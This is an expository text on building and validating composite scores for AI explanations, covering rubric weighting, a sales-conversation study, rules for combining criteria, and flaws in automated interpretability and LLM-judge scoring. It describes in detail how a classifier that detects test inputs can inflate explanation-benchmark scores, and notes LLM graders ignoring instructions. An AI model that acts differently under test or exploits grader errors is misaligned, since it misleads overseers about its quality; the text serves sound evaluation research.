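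Correlations between dimensions also change their influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Even if the dean standardises all three, a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration makes both count for more than publications. The squared correlation with the final index is then 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. Similarly, a rubric with separate marks for clarity, coherence and readability may reward fluent prose three times.

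Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices, including two university league tables, and found that each part's stated weight hardly ever matched its actual influence. In most cases, no set of positive weights could have produced the influence the developers intended, because the parts were too strongly correlated.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that standardising gives extreme values more effect on the total. Standardising also makes an explanation's score depend on which others were in the batch, so a developer who wants to compare this month's explanations with last month's has to use the same averages and standard deviations for both.

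### A sales rubric tested against purchases

One study has tested a composite rubric against a hard outcome, meaning a recorded event rather than an opinion. The study graded sales conversations, so its weights are not evidence about what makes an explanation useful, but it shows how a composite can behave when there is an outcome to check it against.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, studied a Chinese matchmaking platform whose consultants sell memberships to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations with human consultants from 1 to 5 on each of seven dimensions. The platform's records showed that 25 of them had led to a purchase.

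| Dimension | Original weight | New weight | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need elicitation (finding out what the customer wants) | 20% | 10% | 0.368 |
| Pacing (judging when to press on or pause) | 20% | 40% | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 20% | 10% | 0.178 |
| Product accuracy | 10% | 15% | 0.156 |
| Objection handling | 15% | 15% | 0.143 |
| Brand consistency | 5% | 10% | 0.138 |
| Contextual memory (using what the customer said earlier) | 10% | 0% | 0.018 |

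Of the seven dimensions tested, only need elicitation and pacing remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Need elicitation alone correlated more strongly with purchase than the composite did under either the original weights (0.272) or the new ones (0.351).

Chen and colleagues call the 0.272 composite equal-weighted, but its weights ranged from 5% to 20%. They also compared several weightings using a different treatment of missing marks, under which exactly equal weights gave 0.230, the original weights 0.291 and the new weights 0.351.

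The formula suggests that overlap between the dimensions probably weakened the composite more than irrelevant dimensions such as memory did, although the researchers blame the latter. If the seven dimensions had been uncorrelated, an equal-weight composite would have reached about 0.51, even with memory included. The observed 0.230 implies an average correlation of about 0.66 between dimensions. With that much overlap, dropping memory would raise the figure only to about 0.26. These calculations are rough because the study used rank correlations and a few marks were missing.

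Memory also followed the same pattern as polish in the earlier example. Higher memory scores predicted fewer purchases in a statistical model that also included need elicitation, pacing and conversation length. The estimate is unstable because the model had five parameters and the data included only 25 purchases.

### How far to trust the sales result

With 60 conversations, the composite's correlation of 0.272 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.49, and the interval for need elicitation is 0.13 to 0.57. The study therefore doesn't establish that the composite predicts worse than its best dimension. Chen and colleagues did not test the difference, and they describe it as a numerical pattern that fits the theory. Picking the best of seven dimensions after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate its lead. Even memory's true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.28.

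The researchers deliberately oversampled successful conversations. This is a sensible way to study rare events, and it doesn't much affect which dimensions look best. It does raise the composite's correlation with purchase, because a yes-or-no outcome correlates more strongly with a score when both results are common. Customers bought a membership after 42% of the conversations in the sample, but after only 319 of the 59,316 in the full records, or about 0.5%. If buyers and non-buyers differed by the same amount in the full records, which are closer to daily use, the correlation would be only about 0.04 rather than the sample's 0.272.

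The researchers chose the new weights using a pilot of 14 conversations separate from the 60, which is why need elicitation lost half its weight despite having the highest correlation across the 60. But they also tried six weightings on the 60 conversations and highlighted the best. When they fitted weights to some of the 60 and tested them on the rest, the average correlation was 0.294, compared with 0.179 for equal weights. The fitted weights did better in three of four such tests, but each test used only 15 conversations, and the results varied widely.

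The direction of cause is also unclear, because Claude read the customers' replies as well as the consultants' messages, and a customer who already wants to buy can make a consultant's pacing look good. Conversation length does not seem to explain the association with pacing, which became slightly stronger once the researchers controlled for length.

In the pilot, higher scores appeared to go with worse results. Conversations without a sale averaged 2.70, while those with a sale averaged 2.48. But human consultants made all three sales and handled only four of the 14 conversations, while an AI agent handled the other ten. The researchers had also picked the human conversations in a way that favoured successful sales, and the AI conversations for high engagement.

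The AI agent tended to get high marks for memory and low marks for pacing. One of its conversations scored 5 for memory and 1 for pacing, and its total was 2.50, higher than the 2.15 of a human consultant who scored 2 on both and made the sale. Under the new weights, the agent's total would be 1.80 and the consultant's 2.25.

The comparison between sales and failures was therefore mostly a comparison between humans and AI. Among the 60 human conversations, those that led to a purchase scored higher than those that did not (2.82 against 2.46). A study of explanations could make the same mistake if it pooled doctors' explanations with those of a more fluent but less reliable model.

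### When equal weights are good enough

Without outcome data, a developer has to choose weights by judgment, and equal weights are often a good choice. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared equal weights with weights fitted to data. Dawes calls a model proper if its weights are chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, and improper if they are set by intuition, set at random or made equal.

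In one example, a university wanted to use test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how staff would later rate its 111 graduate students. Weighting these measures equally gave a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. Weights fitted to half of the students and tested on the other half gave 0.38, while the admissions committee's ratings, available for only 23 students, gave 0.19.

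Equal weights do well partly because moderate changes in weights barely change a ranking. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at 0.80, and if *X* and *Y* correlate at 0.5, the two sums correlate at 0.93. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample, so Dawes advises having 15 to 20 cases for each predictor before expecting them to do better than equal weights. In an example with 861 psychiatric patients and 11 predictors, fitted weights did better, at 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

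By that rule, a rubric with seven dimensions needs 105 to 140 explanations with measured usefulness before it is worth fitting weights. The weights then need testing on fresh data. The sales study had about nine conversations per dimension.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) supports the same conclusion for language models. It kept a rubric's criteria and the grader's verdicts fixed and changed only how they were combined. Neither a different weighting scheme nor a hierarchy of criteria brought consistent improvements, which suggests that choosing the criteria matters more than weighting them.

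Dawes's argument depends on knowing whether a higher value of each predictor means a better or worse outcome. Experts chose predictors such as grades because they had good reason to think that higher was better. There is often no such reason for explanation metrics. Liedeker and colleagues, for example, found that the diversity of a counterfactual's changes correlated with people's ratings in opposite directions for mushrooms and obesity. If one dimension has a validity of 0.4 and an uncorrelated one has a validity of −0.2, their equally weighted sum has a validity of only 0.14.

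The argument for equal weights also rests on comparisons with fitted weights and expert judgment, not with the best single criterion. Equal weights are therefore defensible when there are few outcome data, the marks are standardised, and there is good reason to think that each criterion helps the reader. Listing seven plausible criteria in a rubric is not in itself a good reason to think that each one helps.

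### Whether strong marks can make up for a failure

A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning a high mark on one criterion can make up for a low mark on another. This suits criteria that can substitute for each other, such as the quality of a diagram and of a worked example that teach the same point. It works poorly for accuracy and clarity, because an inaccurate explanation of a drug interaction can do more harm if it is clear than if it is confusing.

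Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, wanted a score that would penalise explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They use the harmonic mean of plausibility (*P*) and faithfulness (*F*), which equals the ordinary average minus a penalty for the gap between them:

$$\frac{2PF}{P+F} = \frac{P+F}{2} - \frac{(P-F)^2}{2(P+F)}$$

Biomistral, a medical language model, scored 0.766 for plausibility and 0.236 for faithfulness on a set of cases about pain treatment. The table compares it with two invented cases, one in which Biomistral's plausibility rises to a perfect 1 and one in which another model scores 0.45 on both measures. The gate, also invented, rejects any model with faithfulness below 0.4, then averages each remaining model's scores.

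| | *P* | *F* | Equal-weight sum | Harmonic mean | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomistral | 0.766 | 0.236 | 0.501 | 0.361 | 0.236 | Fails |
| Biomistral with perfect plausibility | 1.000 | 0.236 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.236 | Fails |
| Balanced model | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

The weighted sum ranks Biomistral above the balanced model, but the other three rules reverse the order. Perfect plausibility adds 0.117 to Biomistral's weighted sum but 0.021 to its harmonic mean. It adds nothing under the minimum or the gate, so only these two rules fully prevent plausibility from compensating for low faithfulness.

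Each of the stricter rules has a drawback. Taking the minimum ignores any improvement except one to the weakest mark. A gate can pass a text marked 0.41 and fail one marked 0.39, although the grader might swap those marks on a second attempt. Adding more gates also causes more good texts to fail. Suppose a grader wrongly fails a good text on any one criterion 5% of the time, and these errors are independent. With six compulsory checks, as in the rubric by Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, about 26% of good texts would fail at least one.

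A strict rule can also be applied to the result of a lenient one. In LExT, plausibility is the plain average of correctness and consistency. Consistency is 1 minus the variance of a similarity score across repeated answers, and on the pain cases it was between 0.978 and 0.999 for all six models. It therefore added about half a point to every model's plausibility and barely distinguished between them. Meditron, another medical model, had a plausibility of 0.656 even though its correctness was only 0.327. The harmonic mean is applied after this averaging, so it cannot undo the increase.

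*AdaRubric* (2026) scores AI agents on several dimensions at each step of a task. For safety-critical work, where any failed step is disqualifying, it recommends taking the minimum across steps. But it combines the dimensions with a weighted sum, so here too a high score on one dimension can make up for a failing score on another.

Chen and colleagues used a true gate when they later tested versions of the AI sales agent. They rejected the version with the higher quality score (2.99 against 2.91) because it had failed a safety test on recognising a customer's refusal. They also capped the total score at 2.0 if an agent kept selling after five refusals. A cap is a compromise between a gate and a sum, since good marks elsewhere still count, but only up to a limit.

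The choice between these rules should depend on how the criteria affect the reader. If a false explanation would be useless or harmful, explanations should have to pass an accuracy test before clarity counts toward their score. None of the studies described here tested which rule best predicts whether explanations help people. Shailya and colleagues, for instance, did not compare their score with anyone's decisions.

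### When to report the marks separately

A profile lists the mark for each criterion without a total, which avoids committing too early to a rule for combining them. It is most useful when different readers need different things, or when nobody has a good reason for choosing particular weights. In the chess rubric, the empty sentence scored 2 marks higher than the fork sentence on clarity and 1 higher on brevity, but 4 lower on new information, so either could have the higher total, depending on the weights.

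Pan, Xia and colleagues argue in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) that a rubric without a rule for such conflicts does not determine a winner. Under their strictest rule, Pareto dominance, one response beats another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so the chess comparison has no winner.

A developer can often settle a conflict without choosing exact weights. If the weights add up to 1 and new information has a weight of *w*, the empty sentence's lead over the fork sentence is at most 2(1 − *w*) − 4*w*, which is negative when *w* is above one third. Anyone who gives new information more than a third of the weight must therefore prefer the fork sentence, however they divide the rest between clarity and brevity.

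Language models used as graders often settle conflicts between criteria without being told how. Pan and colleagues gave six models lists showing which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. They told the models not to use weights, priorities or majority voting, and to declare the result undetermined if each response was better on at least one criterion. The models handled every case without a conflict correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, and that response always won on more criteria. In effect, the models were adding up the criteria with equal weights, which they had been told not to do.

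Models using extended reasoning broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But a model cannot use reasoning to recover a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, graded actual texts with a rubric that had no rule for conflicts between criteria, it did not state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

Profiles also have limits, because someone who must show a user one explanation still has to choose, and reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward. Adding partial rules about trade-offs lets a developer decide more cases, but those decisions may be less reliable. On one set of human ratings, such rules decided an extra 2.5% of comparisons, but the new decisions disagreed with the rater's overall preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for decisions by Pareto dominance.

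A profile can also be wrong for a particular reader. In another set of human ratings, Pan and colleagues used Pareto dominance to compare responses on each person's own marks, and the result contradicted that person's overall preference in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of other people's marks for the same responses instead, the figure rose to 28.8%.

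## Scores that can be raised without a better explanation

Good weights cannot fix a composite score whose components depend on something other than the explanation. To score explanations, researchers usually have to build test materials, such as texts with words deleted, passages with words marked, or lists of criteria. If a model treats these materials differently from ordinary text, or if the materials reveal the right answer, a score can be high whatever the explanation contains, even if no one intended this.

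### Models that treat the test differently

One example is the removal test, which deletes the words an explanation highlights and measures how much the model's confidence changes. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) examined two such scores from ERASER, a natural language processing (NLP) benchmark, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*.

Suppose a model reads a text *x* and predicts a label. Let *e* be the highlighted words, let *x* \ *e* be the text without them, and let *f* be the model's confidence in the label it predicted for the whole text. The two scores are:

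$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x)$$

Comprehensiveness is high if removing the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence. Sufficiency is high if the model is at least as confident with only those words as with the whole text. (The original benchmark reverses this subtraction, so a lower sufficiency score is better.) Adding the two scores cancels *f*(*x*), so their sum is *f*(*e*) − *f*(*x* \ *e*) and cannot exceed 1.

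Hsia and colleagues raised these scores by adding a second model that detects when a test is under way. For every text in the training set, they made two more versions, one with only the highlighted words and one with everything else. They then trained the second model to tell the three versions apart and, for the fragments, to recognise which label the original model had predicted. The versions are fairly easy to tell apart, because a fragment such as "I this movie. The" doesn't look like a film review.

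The combined system returns the original model's usual output when the classifier detects a whole text. It returns full confidence in the label when the classifier detects only the highlighted words, and no confidence when the classifier detects a text with those words removed. The table shows the effect on the review "I like this movie. The acting is great.", where the explanation highlights "like" and "acting is great".

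| | Original model | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the whole review | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Confidence on the highlighted words | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Confidence on the other words | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The prediction and the highlighted words are the same in both columns, but the scores on the right are the highest possible for a model with a confidence of 0.7.

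In the experiments, the classifier correctly recognised 99% of whole texts, so predictions and explanations almost always stayed the same. Hsia and colleagues tested three explanation methods. Attention highlights the words that the network weights most heavily, integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word, and LIME deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the results. As a baseline, they also highlighted random words. These are the comprehensiveness scores on a set of film reviews:

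| Highlighting method | Original model | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

On average, comprehensiveness rose by 0.59. Sufficiency rose by only 0.05, because the original model was already confident given only the highlighted words. With the classifier, random words scored higher than any real method had scored without it. The ranking of the three methods also reversed, and attention moved from last to first.

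Users want to know why the model classified the whole review as it did, and the combined system classifies whole reviews for the same reasons as before. This is true even though the combined system could be considered a different model, one that does depend on the highlighted words when it receives a fragment.

Developers are unlikely to add such a classifier by accident, but the score has the same weakness even when nobody is trying to game it. A model trained on whole reviews hasn't been trained on fragments like "I this movie. The". Its confidence on them is a by-product of training, and two models that agree on every real review could differ on the fragments. The original model was still 77.7% confident on average after the highlighted words were removed. The score doesn't show whether this is because the explanations missed the important words, the reviews contained other clues, or the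 model tends to be confident about any odd text.

Another set of scores, EVAL-X, was designed to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, such as highlighting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. It uses a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, to check whether the correct label can be predicted from the highlighted words alone.

Hsia and colleagues got around this too. They took the original model's prediction and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. This method uses no information about how the model reached its prediction. With ten words, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, just above the researchers' cutoff for suspecting an encoded answer. With more words, it rose to 92.5%, the same as the original model's accuracy.

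The method for raising the ERASER scores depends on fragments being easy to recognise, so it might fail if an evaluator could delete words and still leave natural text. Hsia and colleagues also reject the defence that raising a benchmark's score is cheating. They argue that benchmarks exist to encourage people to raise their scores, and that work on a good one should lead to real improvements, as efforts to reduce errors on the ImageNet photo collection did for computer vision.

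### How researchers score labels for internal features

Similar problems affect the scores for labels on a network's internal features. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts the first network's activity at each token (a word or part of a word) into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and approximately reconstructs the original activity from that list. Each position in the list is a feature, and many features respond to something people can name.

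One autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that does this with language models. It first records when each feature is active across 10 million tokens of text. It then shows a language model 40 short passages in which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and asks for a description. Finally, another model tests the description on other passages, usually in one of three ways:

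- In simulation, the model predicts how active the feature is at each token. The score is the correlation with the real activity.
- In detection, the model reads whole passages and says which ones activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, the model reads passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Fuzzing and detection are popular partly because they are at least five times cheaper than simulation. They also agree reasonably well with people's judgments. When people rated how well 81 descriptions matched passages, their ratings correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69, simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. None of the three methods tests whether a description predicts what happens when someone changes the feature.

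### A rule that never reads the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the passages used in 1,001 past fuzzing tests, which covered 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The test results came from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. A typical test had 20 passages that activated the feature and five that did not.

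Chen scored the graders by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on active passages and on inactive ones. Always giving the same answer scores 0.5. The language-model graders averaged 0.838. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description or the passage's text, scored 0.979.

The rule works because of how the software prepares the passages. It takes 17 tokens around the point where the feature is most active, so in 91.3% of active passages the peak is on the ninth token, in the middle. It marks every token with at least 30% of the peak's activity, including the peak. Inactive passages have no peak, so the software marks random tokens. But it restarts the random number generator from the same state each time, so it keeps marking the same positions, which almost never include the middle.

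The number of marks also indicates whether a passage is active. Inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9. This is because the software counts every active token when deciding how many marks to put in inactive passages, but leaves the weaker active tokens unmarked in active passages. A rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.969.

Chen gives a limit on how well any such rule can do:

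$$\mathrm{BA} \le \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

BA is balanced accuracy. TV is the total variation distance between the marks in active passages and the marks in inactive ones. To calculate it, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and divide by two. It is 0 if the marks follow the same pattern in both kinds of passage and 1 if the patterns never overlap. Suppose, for example, that the number of marks varies as follows:

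| Number of marks | Active passages | Inactive passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 60% |

The differences are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, so TV is 0.4 and no rule based on the number of marks can score above 0.7. Answering "yes" only when there is one mark scores 0.7, because it accepts 50% of the active passages and rejects 90% of the inactive ones.

The limit holds because a rule's balanced accuracy is (1 + g)/2, where g is the rate at which it returns "yes" for active passages minus the rate for inactive ones. TV is the largest g that any rule based on the marks can produce. The formula also suggests a solution, which is to have the software choose the marks for inactive passages from the same pattern as the marks for active ones. TV would then be 0, and any rule based on marks alone would score 0.5 on average. Chen derived this solution but did not build or test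 such passages.

The comparison between 0.979 and 0.838 relies on marks that Chen had to reconstruct, because Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. A mistake would affect only the positions of the marks in inactive passages. If those positions were completely random, the middle token would be marked in about a fifth of inactive passages, and the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 tests. The rule based on the number of marks does not depend on these positions.

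Other versions of the software have different flaws. Newer Neuronpedia tests on another model, Gemma-2-2B, use longer passages in which the peak can fall anywhere, and the middle-token rule scores only 0.552 on them. Counting marks scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, though this result covers only 12 features. In the current version of Paulo and colleagues' software, inactive passages always have a mark on the 25th of 32 tokens, while only 4.3% of active passages do. That version also shows ten of each feature's 50 active test passages to the model that writes the description. A description that fits those ten passages unusually well will score higher, even if it is no better in general.

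### Whether the graders used the shortcut

The graders didn't necessarily use a shortcut just because one existed. The middle-token rule gives the wrong answer in a few passages. For each of three language models, Chen found 11 active passages with no mark in the middle and five inactive passages with one. The models accepted nine or ten of the active passages and rejected all five inactive ones, so they seem to have judged the words rather than the position of the marks. They may still have counted the marks, since their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where counting worked well, but this could also be because some features are easier to recognise.

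Chen also built 64-token passages without the position clue, so the peak could be anywhere. Chen ran simulation tests on these passages and on the stored Neuronpedia passages, using Jev, a commercial model that chooses between set answers, and an open version of Meta's Llama. As a control, Chen also gave each model shuffled descriptions, which belonged to other features. The scores are average correlations over 49 features.

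| | Stored passages | New passages | New passages, shuffled descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.478 | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama | 0.386 | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Always predicting activity on the middle token | 0.720 | 0.003 | not applicable |

On the stored passages, both models did worse than a rule that ignores the description. That rule was useless on the new passages, where the models did far better with the right description than with a shuffled one. The models can therefore get information from a description, but this is clear only from the results on the new passages.

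The position clue did not clearly change which features scored best. Jev's scores on the two sets of passages had a rank correlation of 0.732. Chen concluded, under a decision rule written before the analysis, that the study had not shown any harm to the ranking. The study used one grader and 49 features, so it could have missed a partial reordering. But Jev scored lower on the new passages for 44 of the 49 features. The new passages were also longer and included more inactive text, so the position clue may account for only part of the drop. A developer who compared scores from the two sets could still mistake a difference in passages for a difference in descriptions.

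Training makes shortcuts more worrying. Chen trained a small model to predict feature activity on the stored passages, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same kind of model reached 0.438 when trained without any descriptions, so most of what could be learned from these passages did not depend on the descriptions.

Scores can depend on arbitrary choices even when there is no obvious clue. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) changed one step of the pipeline at a time and measured how consistently each feature scored. They used the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. When they drew new example passages from the same collection of text, this correlation was about zero for simulation in both language models they studied. Average scores looked stable,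 but the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring from another about as much as expected by chance.

Rewording the descriptions without changing their meaning had little effect on simulation scores, with intraclass correlations of 0.86 and 0.93. The correlations for fuzzing scores were only 0.24 and 0.27. A developer could therefore get a higher fuzzing score by trying several wordings of the same description.

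### Good scores for a network that has learned nothing

Researchers also use these scores to judge whether an autoencoder has found something meaningful in a network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with networks that had learned nothing. Transformers are the kind of network behind most language models. The study used Pythia, a family of transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

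- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all of its parameters replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time

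For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 features, generated descriptions and scored them by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that scores distinguished trained from random networks.

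The control's low score suggests that the graders did not rely only on where the marks were. If they had, they should have done well on the control too, because its passages went through the same software. They needed features with a consistent link to words, which random networks have. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word. One feature of a random network responded to "tasks" and was described as responding mostly to nouns for tasks and jobs.

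That description is fairly accurate, so its score is justified, but a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found concepts the network learned. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference between random and trained networks that the average score did not show. In random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained network, activity became more spread out in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens while still matching their descriptions.

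The study therefore shows that the average score is poor evidence that autoencoders find anything meaningful in trained models. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show they find nothing meaningful. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) has since replicated the result in another model. It found high detection scores for a random version of GPT-2, although the features changed each time the researchers trained a new autoencoder.

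In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. The autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity using one direction for each feature. The researchers set these directions at random and let them move only slightly during training. The features still scored 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

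This result is less damaging than it looks. The limit was a cosine similarity of 0.8, which let a feature move about 37 degrees. The main model studied has a 2,304-dimensional space, where a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction worth learning. A feature that moves 37 degrees towards such a direction reaches a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it, so the limit left plenty of room to learn. Detection also depends on when a feature is active, and the part of the autoencoder that determines this was free to learn. When the researchers fixed that part at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

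### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

Rubric scores for ordinary prose can also reflect something other than the text being graded. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote specific criteria. Four language models responded to the conversations, and a fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether each response met each criterion. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict Qwen's judgments from the wording of the criteria alone.

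On criteria it had not seen, the classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.801 and 0.881, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy matters because most verdicts were the same. For one model's answers, always predicting the more common verdict would have given 89.4% accuracy but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

A perfect grader's verdicts could also be predictable without reading the answers, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Most answers to a medical question will advise seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse, but few will give the exact starting dose of a particular drug. So the classifier's success does not show that Qwen ignored the answers.

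To test this more directly, Bagaria and colleagues had another model write two answers for each of 493 criteria, one that met the criterion and one that did not. Qwen passed the good answer and failed the bad one in 37.7% of the pairs, did the reverse in 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the remaining 44.4%. It therefore judged roughly 60% of the individual answers correctly. A rule that looked only at the criterion would have judged exactly half correctly, because it would always give both answers in a pair the same verdict.

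The researchers also kept the answers the same and reversed the meaning of the criteria. Qwen's verdict changed accordingly in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. It usually failed the answer under both versions. This may sometimes have been correct. For example, an answer that doesn't mention emergency care should fail both "recommends emergency care" and "advises against emergency care".

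Qwen2.5-7B is a small model by current standards, and stronger graders would probably do better. Mistral-7B, which wrote the paired answers, may not always have met or broken the criterion as intended, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand. But the dependence on wording matters for any grader. A developer can raise the share of criteria that explanations meet by writing easier criteria, and a model in training can exploit a grader's errors. A developer can learn little from a pass rate of 80% without knowing what pass rate a poor explanation would get on the same criteria.

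### Reporting scores beside controls

The remedy in all of these cases is to report each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation and the same grader's score with shuffled or random explanations. Chen treats a score as evidence about an explanation only if the grader scores higher than every rule that ignores the explanation, and if shuffling the explanations lowers the grader's score to the level of those rules or below.

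Both comparisons are necessary because the middle-token rule shows how high a score someone could get without an explanation, and the shuffle shows how much of its score a particular grader gets without the right one. On the stored Neuronpedia passages, Jev kept only 6% of its score when Chen shuffled the descriptions, so it was clearly using them. Yet it scored lower than the middle-token rule, which revealed a flaw in the passages that the shuffle alone would not have shown.

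Developers should choose the rules before seeing the results, because a rule chosen afterwards can look better than it is. On Chen's new passages, the best single position for predicting activity in all features scored 0.015. Choosing the best position for each feature, using the real activity, raised the score to 0.171. Llama's score of 0.194 was not clearly better than that, although no one could use the per-feature rule in practice.

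The right control depends on the claim. To test whether an explanation method finds the words a model relies on, a developer can run the same deletion test on randomly chosen words. In the study by Hsia and colleagues, LIME's lead over random words fell from 0.37 to 0.17 once each had its own classifier, even though LIME's score more than doubled. To test whether features reflect what a network has learned, a developer should compare them with features from a random network. For a rubric, a developer can pair each good answer with a bad one on the same criterion, so that the criterion alone doesn't reveal which answer is good.

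Researchers can design a score that passes such a test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activity, using two collections of annotated images. Only the study's own scores clearly separated the trained autoencoders from the other two, and one of those scores, TAPAScore, fell almost to zero for the untrained and random versions. The drawback is that these tests need concept annotations, unlike automated scoring.

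The same check works for written explanations. Suppose a bank grades its explanations of loan refusals out of 100, and the average is 85. It then swaps the explanations between applicants and grades them again. Marks for grammar and clarity should stay the same, but marks for accuracy should fall sharply, because each applicant now has someone else's reasons. If the average falls only to 80, nearly all of the score comes from qualities unrelated to the applicant's case. Shuffling would also reveal that "This move is the most advantageous", the sentence from the chess experiment, is empty, because it fits every puzzle equally well. A sentence about forking the king and rook would be false for most of them.

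## What happens when outputs are selected by an imperfect score

Even a score that passes both of these controls will be an imperfect guide to usefulness. This may not matter much if a developer only reports a system's average score. It matters more in best-of-*n* sampling, where a developer might generate 100 explanations of the same decision and show users the one with the highest score, because the score's errors then affect which explanation people read.

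Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which pursuing a measure can weaken its link to the goal:

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also tends to choose a large error. For example, the top explanation out of 100 is probably one that the grader overrated.
- Extremal: the highest scores lie outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. For example, longer explanations might teach more as long as all of them are under 200 words, but the search for a top score could turn up one of 2,000 words that nobody finishes.
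- Causal: someone changes a thing that accompanies the goal but doesn't produce it. For example, explanations with citations might help more because careful writers cite sources, so making a model add a citation to every explanation would raise the score without making the explanations any more careful.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the measure. For example, a supplier that knows a hospital's rubric could write explanations that echo its wording in order to win a contract.

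Selection is enough to cause the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law. The causal variant requires someone to intervene, and the adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. The regressional variant is the mildest of the four, but Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable because every inexact measure contains some error.

### A noisy score helps less than it seems to

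Suppose that scores and usefulness are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes how one changes with the other on average. Let their correlation be *r*, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. An explanation with a score of *s* then has an expected usefulness of *rs*. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of *n* explanations, the expected usefulness of the choice is:

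$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{chosen}}] = r \, e_n$$

Here *e<sub>n</sub>* is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. The table compares choosing by usefulness itself to choosing by a score that has a correlation of 0.3 with usefulness.

| Number of explanations | Expected usefulness, choosing by score | Expected usefulness, choosing by usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.54 |
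| 100 | 0.75 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 3.24 |

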